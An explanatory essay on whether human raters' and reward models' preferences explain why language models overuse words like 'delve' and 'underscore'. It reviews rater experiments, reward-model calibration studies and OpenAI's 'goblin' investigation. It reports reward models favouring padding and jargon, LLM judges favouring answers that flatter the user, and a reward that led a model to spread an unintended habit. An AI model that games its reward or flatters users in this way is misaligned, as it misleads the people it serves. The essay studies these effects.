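# Do human raters and reward models prefer ornate words, and does that explain why language models overuse them?

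## Which words are overused, and how a rater's choice can reach a model

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Words like "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" appear far more often in their output than in comparable writing by people, and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 the same words began to spread through scientific papers. Linguists who study this call it lexical overuse when a model uses a word more often than people do in the same kind of text. The words a model overuses most are its signature words.

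This overuse is odd because a language model learns to write from human text, so it should use words about as often as people do. One possible explanation is a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. If they tend to choose answers containing "intricate", a model trained on their choices could learn to use the word more often.

### The words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, listed words that language models overuse, following three steps. They measured each word's frequency, in occurrences per million, across 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature.

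First they found about 7,300 words whose rate rose significantly between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the steepest rises, they removed words with an obvious cause ("omicron", "metaverse") until they had 50 that nothing in science or world events explained. Next they took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one and then write a new abstract from the summary, and checked which words the machine versions used significantly more than the originals. Twenty-one words were on both lists, and they called these focal words. The comparison with ChatGPT's own writing excluded words such as "mash", which rose tenfold in PubMed over the same years but which ChatGPT does not overuse.

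Three of the 21 give an idea of the scale. All figures are occurrences per million words, from Juzek and Ward.

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | Abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 | Abstracts by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |

ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" at roughly 870 times its 2020 rate in PubMed. Between one OpenAI model and a later one, the rate of "delves" fell to an eighth and the rate of "underscores" rose seventeenfold. The last column comes from a slightly different prompt, which could explain small differences but is unlikely to fully explain the large ones.

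Juzek and Ward's list favors words that used to be rare, because they ranked words by percentage growth. They also counted inflected forms separately, so "delve" fills four of the 21 places. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, gave the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts to six families of open models and compared the continuations with the real second halves. They instead ranked words by the absolute difference in the share of 50-word stretches that contained them. For the chat versions, the words near the top include "furthermore" (in about 8 more stretches per hundred than in the human text), "additionally", "highlight", "potential" and "crucial". *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which ranks words by ratio, also has "crucial" and "potential" on its English list, along with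 showier words such as "revolutionize". Models therefore overuse many ordinary formal words as well as ornate ones, so an explanation that covers only ornate words is incomplete.

Current models still overuse certain words, but mostly different ones from earlier models. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", while some now often use "via" and "beyond" in paper titles. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, eleven of seventeen marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026. The largest recent count is from the marketing agency Graphite. In its report *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the well-known words less than human writers do, but overuses around 3,700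 other words and phrases. Fewer than half of the items found in Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol are common to both. Graphite's follow-up on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 2,548 items that the model uses at least twice as often as humans do, according to Franzen (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*. Both totals include phrases and sentence patterns as well as single words. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* that there are still few academic measurements of the newest models.

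Which words a model overuses seems to depend more on its release year than on its maker. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compares five models and finds that EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from December 2024, overuses much the same Korean words as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, while the 2026 models overuse a different set. Five models is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the taste of one company's raters cannot fully explain it. Either raters at different companies share a taste that shifts over time, or the companies' training data have something else in common.

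### From a choice to a score

A chat model is trained in several stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in order. The first produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar, because text on the internet changes subject in this way.

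In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but the text now consists of questions with good replies. In the third stage, preference tuning, the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. These two stages produce an instruct model, the kind people chat with. Many recent training recipes add a round on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where raters' taste plays no part.

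An SFT example shows the model which word comes next at every point, whereas a preference judgement shows only that one whole answer was better than another. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of stylistic preferences that people find hard to quantify, so it is a natural place to look for the origin of a stylistic habit.

Raters are shown two outputs and must "pick the better one, again and again", as the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* puts it. The work is often badly paid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists time pressure and ambiguity among the things that affect these judgements, and notes that two reasonable raters may disagree. In this basic format, raters don't mark individual words and don't have to give reasons. The record of a single choice therefore can't show whether the word "intricate"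 swayed the rater, and any such influence can appear only as a tendency across many choices.

In openly published training recipes, the rater is commonly a strong language model, known as an LLM judge. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Raters can compare only so many answers, and training needs a verdict on far more. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the choices they have. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, the score r. The standard way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices:

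P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

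The formula also runs backwards, which makes it possible to compare experiments on people with experiments on reward models:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that are identical except that one has "intricate" where the other has "complex". A pair whose two versions differ only in the feature under test is called a counterfactual pair. If raters choose the "intricate" version 60% of the time (its preference share), a reward model that learned their preference accurately would score that version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. This is because a model that scores the "intricate" version d points higher has an average loss of −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d) on these pairs, which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6. A preference share of 52% corresponds to a difference of only 0.08 points, and a share of 75% to 1.10.

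Once the reward model is trained, the chat model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. This relative change replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

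### Where the chain can break

The rater explanation of lexical overuse thus has three links:

1. Raters choose answers that contain signature words more often than comparable answers that lack them.
2. The reward model learns this preference, or exaggerates it.
3. Training on the score raises the frequency of the words.

Juzek and Ward suggest why raters might prefer ornate words. A rater in a hurry may judge a text by its vocabulary, because words are quicker to check than content and impressive ones can pass for quality. In Juzek and Ward's later experiment, paid testers did lean towards texts with such words. But a hurried rater may instead judge by length or tidy layout, and may then have no preference for a word like "intricate".

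At the second link, a reward model can understate or overstate raters' preference for a word. It is trained only on verdicts on whole answers, so it could easily miss a 52% preference for a word that appears in a small fraction of them. If better answers happen to contain more formal words, it may learn to reward those words when raters preferred something else about the answers. The reward model also starts as a language model, so it may already associate formal words with quality before it is trained on any rater's choices.

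As for the third, training can promote a word only if the language model already uses it sometimes, because the reward model scores answers that the language model itself wrote. Differences in length, tone and correctness also affect the score and can outweigh a gain of 0.41 points for one word. So even if raters prefer a word and the reward model learns that preference perfectly, the finished model may not use the word noticeably more often.

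Preference tuning could cause the overuse even if not all of these links hold. A reward model with its own bias toward ornate words could produce overuse through the second and third links even if the raters were neutral. When an LLM judge makes the choices, the preference at the first link is the model's, not a human's. DPO merges the last two links, so there is no separate score to inspect for bias.

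Juzek and Ward list several other candidate causes, including model architecture and the mere request to write scientifically, and they expect more than one to be at work. Four rivals to the rater explanation need no rater who likes the words:

- Pretraining text: the words are already frequent in some of the text from which the base model learned.
- SFT examples: the example answers are full of the words, and the model copies them.
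- Imitation of other models: developers train on answers from an older chat model, and its vocabulary comes along.
- Narrowing of word choice: training makes output less varied, so a word that was already the likeliest option crowds out its synonyms.

Models could plausibly pick up overused words by imitating other models, since Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT. Comparisons between base and instruct models suggest that pretraining text is not the main cause, but on their own they cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the SFT before it.

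Most of the dispute over the rater explanation concerns its first two links, and there are three views. The first is that human raters do favour signature words, perhaps only slightly, and that training enlarges the preference. The second is that the preference comes from the reward model, which rewards certain words more than people would. The third is that people and reward models both favour plain, familiar words, so the ornate ones must reach the language model some other way.

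## The view that human raters favour these words

The case that people like signature words rests mainly on one experiment. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked 400 people to choose between two versions of scientific abstracts, one with more of the words that a chat model overuses. The people whose ratings they kept chose the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

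Juzek and Ward expected raters' preference for these words to be "so slight that it has obscured this very link" between preference tuning and overuse. Their experiment tests whether the preference exists but does not test whether training magnifies it.

### Why a rater might reward a rare word

Juzek and Ward argue that hurried raters may take certain words as a sign of quality. This applies most clearly when the rater doesn't know the subject. A rater who knows little about kidneys might need an hour to check two answers about kidney disease, but only seconds to notice that one sounds more like a specialist. Judging by vocabulary works fairly well with human writers, because someone who uses a field's terms with ease has usually studied the field. It works much less well with a language model, which can produce those terms even when the content is wrong.

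People who mark essays seem to give higher marks to writing with rarer words. In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) collected 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University whose first language was English. Five writing tutors marked the essays from 1 to 6, using a standard guide for the SAT, an American college admission test. A program then measured 53 features of each essay, including how common its words are in general English.

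Essays with more common words tended to get lower marks, with a correlation of −0.35. In a regression with two other measures, word frequency accounted for 7.9% of the variation in marks and sentence complexity for 11.8%. When McNamara and colleagues split 80 of the essays into a better and a worse group, the groups differed in word frequency by about half a standard deviation (a partial eta squared of 0.06, meaning the split explains about 6% of the variation in word frequency). One high-scoring essay, on television as the opium of the masses, contains "apathy", "stupor" and "comatose".

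The program also measured cohesion, the connecting words and repetitions that help a reader follow a text. None of its 26 cohesion measures was related to the marks. These tutors apparently did not reward writing for being easy to read, which is some evidence against the view that readers naturally favour plainer text.

The rare words themselves may not have earned the marks. McNamara and colleagues think that markers may look for sophisticated language as a sign of skill, but also that skilled writers know more words and have more attention to spare for finding them. In that case the rare words may simply occur in essays that are better anyway. The tutors also had to consider vocabulary, because their marking guide required it to be "varied, accurate, and apt" for a top mark. Someone who rates chatbot answers may have no such instruction.

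Other studies of marking mostly found a link in the same direction. In a 2018 study of essays by second-language writers, Kim and Crossley used lexical decision times, which measure how long people take to recognise a string of letters as a real word and are longer for rare and abstract words. Crossley and Kyle report in *Assessing Writing with the Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Lexical Sophistication* that these times explained more of the variance in essay quality than any other measure in the study. Crossley (2020), in *Linguistic features in writing quality and development*, reviewed the wider literature and found that better marks generally go with rarer, longer and less familiar words, in both first and second languages. In some studies, though, the better essays had words that are easier to picture, perhaps because good writers give specific evidence for their claims.

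Crossley is an author of all these works, so *L2 writing and its internal correlates*, a meta-analysis of writing in a second language, is a useful check. It combines 103 studies with 15,537 participants. The mean correlation between marks and vocabulary complexity was 0.295, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. Fluency (0.570) and accuracy (0.477) correlated much more strongly with marks. Crossley likewise considers length probably the best predictor of a text's mark.

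The essay studies make a preference for rare words plausible, but essay marking is quite different from preference tuning. McNamara and colleagues' tutors had trained together until their marks agreed closely, so their marking isn't evidence that haste makes people rely on vocabulary. However, two answers from the same chat model seldom differ much in spelling or grammar. If they are also about equally long, raters can't use the cues that matter most in essay marking, and vocabulary could count for more than it does with essays.

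### Finding the words that training may have promoted

To test the idea on signature words, Juzek and Ward needed a list of words that preference tuning might have promoted. They had found a hint that such words exist in 2024, when they compared base and instruct versions of Llama by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Abstracts full of the overused words had lower perplexity under the instruct version, so training after the base stage had made such text more probable.

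For the new study, Juzek and Ward took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chat models were widely available, and dropped those under 40 words, which left 9,853. They cut each abstract in half and asked two small models, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, to continue from the first half. Each model has about three billion parameters. They chose Llama because Meta was the only major developer that had released both a base and an instruct version at the time.

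OpenAI's GPT-4o cleaned the output by removing repeated sentences and remarks to the user. This left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. Another program labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its forms, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together while the verb "run" and the noun "run" counted separately. Juzek and Ward then compared how often each model used each word and kept the statistically significant differences.

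The table shows some of the words with the steepest rises. The rates are from Juzek and Ward and are in occurrences per million words. The last column uses the score explained below.

| Word | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | Increase | Score per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 8.34 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 4.79 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% | 3.12 |
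| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 2.83 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 2.59 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% | 1.60 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1,477% | 1.48 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did. It also used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves of the abstracts. Juzek and Ward gathered 32 words that earlier research had described as typical of language models, and 28 of them were on the Llama list. Although the list comes from comparing two models, it therefore also captures lexical overuse.

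Some of the words are on the list by accident. "Radar" rose because several abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, probably has a similar explanation. Several others, such as "firstly" and "secondly", help organise a text and are hardly ornate.

Like other comparisons of base and instruct models, this one cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT or of Meta's work on safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the most likely cause because the other steps have no known effect on word choice. That argument is weak by itself, so the list is better treated as a set of candidate words to test on people.

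### Scoring a text

Juzek and Ward next needed a way to measure how heavily a text uses the candidate words. They call their measure the LHF-Score, after "learning from human feedback", their term for RLHF and DPO together. The score of a word w is its percentage increase from Base to Instruct, divided by 1,000:

LHF-Score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (rate in Instruct − rate in Base) / (rate in Base)

For "underscore", the rates in the table give 100 × (124.9 − 4.3) / 4.3, an increase of about 2,805%. The unrounded rates give 2,829%, so each use adds 2.83 points. "Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, adds 1.16. "Of", which rose by 2%, adds only 0.002, so ordinary words have almost no effect. A text's score is the sum over its words, so an abstract with one "underscore" and one "necessitate" gets 4.31 points from those two words.

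Dividing by the rate in Base gives rare words great weight. In a text of 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences, so a single extra "nuanced" from Base would have cut that word's score by a third or a half. The formula is also undefined for a word that Base never used. It is good enough for separating texts with many candidate words from texts with few, but a score of 8 does not mean that training promoted a word twice as strongly as one that scored 4.

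### Building the pairs

Juzek and Ward say that in the ideal experiment, a model would write two random versions of an abstract, tens of thousands of times, and people would choose between them. But a small preference takes many ratings to detect. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), detecting a preference share of 50.5% takes about 78,000 ratings, while detecting one of 52.4% takes only about 3,400. They therefore looked for pairs whose vocabulary differed as much as possible.

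They started from 50 random PubMed abstracts from 2020. GPT-4o reduced each to a list of keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 different 100-word abstracts from each list, 25,000 in total. The versions of each abstract should have had much the same content, since they came from the same keywords and the same model.

Juzek and Ward then kept only the versions that were 90 to 110 words long and contained none of the 21 focal words from their 2024 paper, such as "delve", "realm" and "groundbreaking". People had begun to associate these words with AI, and participants in their earlier experiment had reacted much more negatively to "delve" than to other buzzwords. If such words had stayed in, a dislike of machine-sounding text could have hidden a preference for formal vocabulary.

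After these steps 8,710 versions remained, an average of 174 for each original abstract. For each abstract, Juzek and Ward took the versions with the highest and lowest LHF-Scores, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps. In two cases these versions differed too much in length, so they used the next best. The high-score versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-score versions averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

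A gap of 5.5 points can come from very few words. Two uses of "underscore" add about that much, and a single "nuanced" scores more than an average high-score abstract does in total. Many participants must have been choosing between two competent abstracts on the same subject that differed noticeably in only a handful of words. The abstracts would also have differed in other ways, because Llama wrote each version afresh, whereas a word-swap probe would have changed only the words being tested.

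In one respect this is closer to real preference tuning than a word-swap probe would be, because raters in training also compare whole answers to the same request, often from the same model, and nobody tells them to look at the vocabulary.

### The rater test

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them an average of $15 an hour. They chose people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. The participants saw two abstracts side by side and had to indicate "which alternative you overall prefer".

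Each participant rated 25 pairs, including 20 critical pairs from the set of 30. Of the other five, one was a calibration item at the start with a deliberately poor version, and two similar items tested the participant's English. The remaining two were traps that contained, in the middle of the text, a sentence instructing the reader to click on the left button because this was not a real item. The software randomised which version appeared on the left.

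Almost half of the participants failed the checks:

- 11 people rated fewer than 10 pairs.
- 158 people did not answer both traps correctly.
- 18 more rated at least five pairs too fast.

Juzek and Ward rejected a rating as too fast only if it took less than 40% of the minimum time needed to read the text. They took that minimum from a published estimate of 225 milliseconds plus 25 for each character. For a text of 750 characters, roughly the length of one of these abstracts, the estimate is 19 seconds and the limit is under 8. Participants could therefore skim, or read only part of each abstract, and still have their ratings counted.

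The exclusions removed 187 people, or 46.8%, a rate Juzek and Ward describe as in line with similar earlier work. That left 213 participants and 4,039 ratings, about 135 for each pair.

The failure rate suggests that many paid raters don't read the texts closely, as the argument about hurried raters assumes. But it also means that the experiment left out many of the people to whom the argument best applies. If skimmers rely on impressive words more than careful readers do, real raters' preference could be stronger than the one measured here. If skimmers instead click at random, their choices would pull the share towards 50%. The published figures don't show which is true.

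Of the 4,039 ratings, 52.4% favoured the high-score version and 47.6% the low-score version. That works out at about 2,117 choices against 1,922. If participants had no preference, each version would get about 2,019.5, and the chi-square test measures how far the real counts are from that:

χ² = (2,117 − 2,019.5)² / 2,019.5 + (1,922 − 2,019.5)² / 2,019.5 ≈ 9.4

If raters had chosen at random, a gap this large would appear in only about two of every thousand experiments. But the preference is tiny. A person who rated all 20 critical pairs would choose the high-score version 10.5 times on average, compared with 10 by chance.

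Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same average of 52.4%, but the very strong significance they report comes from comparing that share with zero, not 50%. They also noticed that participants favoured the low-score version when the high-score version contained "nuanced", though they had not planned to test this.

### What the experiment supports

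Juzek and Ward conclude that participants "systematically and significantly prefer" the versions with more of the candidate words, and that lexical overuse is "at least partly the product" of learning from human feedback. They say other possible causes still need systematic study.

The best argument for their conclusion is that the prediction could easily have failed. They chose the words only because Llama Instruct used them more than Llama Base did. If Instruct had learned them by copying example answers or an older model's output, people would have had no particular reason to like them, and a share of 50% or somewhat less would have been just as likely. The list also contained words like "radar", which nobody would expect to influence a rater. Such words raise a text's score without making it more attractive, so if anything they make a real preference harder to detect.

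The argument is weakened because the pairs differed in more than the words. Versions with more candidate words might also have had a sentence structure that people like. Juzek and Ward mention this possibility. They saw no clear pattern of this kind when they read through the pairs, but they do not rule it out.

Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that their study is narrow. It covers one family of models and one kind of English, that of scientific abstracts. The sample has about two million words from each model, so a word can make the list because of the topics that happened to be included, and a larger sample would remove some of these words. For ethical and practical reasons, they could not fully reproduce raters' working conditions, and they call the link to human language use "somewhat preliminary".

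The restriction to scientific English may matter more than it seems, because readers of an abstract on an unfamiliar medical subject have little to judge it by except how expert it sounds. If the request is for a recipe or a message to a friend, the same readers can judge the content directly and may find "necessitate" ridiculous. A preference for formal words in abstracts would explain why models overuse them in academic writing, but not why the same words turn up elsewhere, unless training on one kind of text also affects how models write other kinds.

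The experiment also doesn't show why participants preferred the high-score versions. Besides the task itself, Juzek and Ward mention the raters' age, location and dialect as possible reasons. They didn't vary the time available or the participants' knowledge of the subject, so the experiment doesn't directly test the argument about haste.

### Words that raters would not recognise

If the result holds, it is valuable mainly because Juzek and Ward left out the 21 words best known as marks of machine writing. Raters who compared answers before ChatGPT came out could not have known "delve" as such a mark, because nobody had noticed it yet. Many readers had noticed it by the time of the experiment, so a test that used "delve" would have measured a reaction that did not exist when models first acquired the habit. Removing the best-known words put participants in roughly the position of those early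 raters, who had no reason to be suspicious of formal vocabulary.

The drawback is that the experiment provides no direct evidence about the words that started the discussion. It seems reasonable to apply the result to "intricate", one of the 21, but doing so assumes that early raters felt about that word as these participants felt about words like "necessitate".

If raters like a word only until they recognise it as typical of chatbots, this could also help to explain why signature words change from one generation of models to the next. Raters who associate "delve" with chatbots would mark it down, but they could still favour equally formal words that nobody has noticed. The decline of "delve" and "intricate" in newer models fits this account, though developers could have caused much the same decline by suppressing those words on purpose.

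## The view that reward models favour certain words more than people do

Juzek and Ward's participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, which is barely a preference. Another view of lexical overuse is that it doesn't require a stronger preference from raters. A reward model trained on nearly indifferent choices can learn a strong preference from a slight one, or favour certain words that the raters never preferred.

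Part of the difference follows from how reward models score answers. If raters choose the answer with "intricate" 54% of the time, a reward model that learned their preference perfectly would add 0.16 points for the word every time. Between two otherwise identical answers, the one with "intricate" would always score higher. So a test that only counts which answer scores higher can make an accurate reward model appear to favour the word far more strongly than the raters did.

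A reward model can also come to favour technical terms more than people do if better answers happen to contain more of them, and it can inherit preferences from the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten open reward models and traces some of their biases to that starting model, though it covers values rather than vocabulary.

### People and reward models on jargon

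Researchers need to show people and reward models the same pairs of answers to find out whether their preferences differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. Jargon is the closest of the five to signature words.

For the jargon pairs, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with specialist terminology, and rewrote that version in simple language for non-experts. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so that any side effect of rewriting would appear in both. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the plain version mentions "healthy blood pressure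 and body weight", while the jargon version has "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

For each pair, three people picked a winner or declared a tie, and the majority decided. The raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. They had to justify each choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than a hurried rater would.

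Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same pairs through four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All four had learned from version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, a widely used mixture of preference datasets. Three LLM judges also took part: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results rest on two measures:

- Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the version with more jargon gets the higher score.
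- Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

The human majority chose the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, but they did not favour it over the plain version. The paper's summary reports that models favour the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, but that figure is an average over all five features. List formatting, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time, raises the average.

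The judges leaned clearly towards plain language over jargon, but majority voting makes their preference look stronger than it was. Of the 100 pairs, 91 had a clear majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 77.3% agreement on those pairs, which implies that the three judges were unanimous on 29 and split two to one on the other 62. Leaving aside any votes for a tie, between 30% and 44% of the individual votes went to the jargon version, depending on how many of the unanimous verdicts favoured it.

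Miscalibration on jargon was above 50%. If the reward models' choices had been completely unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed about this often:

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

The first term covers pairs in which the reward model chose jargon and people did not, and the second covers the reverse. The observed disagreement rate was no lower than the sum of these terms, so the scores did not help predict when people would accept technical language. A rule that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs.

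The LLM judges disagreed with people most over length and vagueness. They also chose answers that flattered the user about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time. Their handling of jargon was not among their most serious faults.

### What the training data taught

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in the Skywork training data. They had GPT-4o label 2,500 of the pairs for jargon. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. If jargon accounted for this whole imbalance, a reward model trained on the data would add 0.18 points for it.

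If reward models exaggerated small imbalances in their training data, the four models should have chosen jargon well over 54.4% of the time once the experiment isolated it. They chose it 47.5% of the time, so there is no sign of exaggeration for jargon. The two sets of human choices differed more. Whoever made the choices in the training data slightly favoured answers with jargon, while Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges mostly rejected it.

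Their explanation is that people notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two answers, whereas in ordinary data it comes with other differences. An answer full of technical terms may also be more detailed or accurate, and raters may choose it despite the terms. A reward model trained on such choices has little chance to learn that people dislike the terms themselves. A chat model trained on its scores would not be rewarded for jargon on average, but it would not be penalised for using jargon that readers dislike.

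The paper finds a bigger gap across all five features. On the rewritten pairs, reward models tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36 between the amount of the feature and their choices), while people slightly tended to choose the answer with less (−0.12). For example, the reward models chose the padded version over the shorter one 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. List formatting was an exception, because people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did.

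It was easy to make the reward models choose jargon less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 750 of these altered pairs and 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. Afterwards, the reward models chose jargon about 22% of the time, almost the same as people. This was a drop of 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

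Miscalibration fell by 17.0 points, with a wide interval of 2.9 to 31.1. The reward models still disagreed with people on at least a third of the pairs. They had learned how often people reject jargon, but apparently not which answers people reject it in. The retraining also can't confirm that the original imbalance caused the models' tolerance of jargon. The new pairs always put the jargon in the losing answer, which would probably have lowered its score whatever the cause.

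By "jargon", Bharadwaj and colleagues mean technical terminology, which is similar to ornate diction but not the same. Most adults know what "intricate" and "underscore" mean, but few could explain "adipocyte lipolysis". Readers may reject an answer containing such terms because it is hard to follow, especially when the question came from the general public and the answer was rewritten for experts. People may not dislike signature words as much as they dislike jargon, and reward models may differ less from people in how they judge those words.

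### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a reward favouring particular words comes from OpenAI's investigation of its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why those models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though it thinks the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company looked into the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the review. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

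Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. This option instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

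OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word.

This was true in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI does not give the share of individual comparisons that the creature words won, or the size of their advantage, which may have been very large or very small within any one dataset.

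Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins also turned up without them. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training in both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. If the rate under Nerdy tripled, for example, the rate elsewhere roughly tripled too, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and it describes a loop that could strengthen such a habit:

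1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these outputs as SFT examples.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 supported the fourth step. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same pattern, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

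OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered them out of the training data. Those training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. For Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

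The evidence for OpenAI's account is good, because the company could inspect the rewards, the training outputs and the use of the finished model. However, OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Its comparison also did not isolate the effect of the word "goblin", since outputs containing it may have been more playful and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Either way, the reward would have led the chat model to mention goblins more often.

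The case is a less complete explanation of ornate vocabulary. "Goblin" is a playful word, and the reward that favoured it was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI also does not say that raters' choices produced this reward. It might have come from a reward model fitted to human judgements, or from an LLM judge given a written description of the personality. The case therefore shows that a reward can change a model's habits, but leaves open whether raters' preferences shaped that reward.

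Still, the "goblin" case suggests how a word like "underscore" could spread without anyone liking it. OpenAI meant to reward a manner, and the model used "goblin" as one way of producing it. A reward for sounding thorough or professional could promote formal words in the same way. This is an analogy, and nobody has traced a formal signature word to a particular reward as OpenAI did with "goblin".

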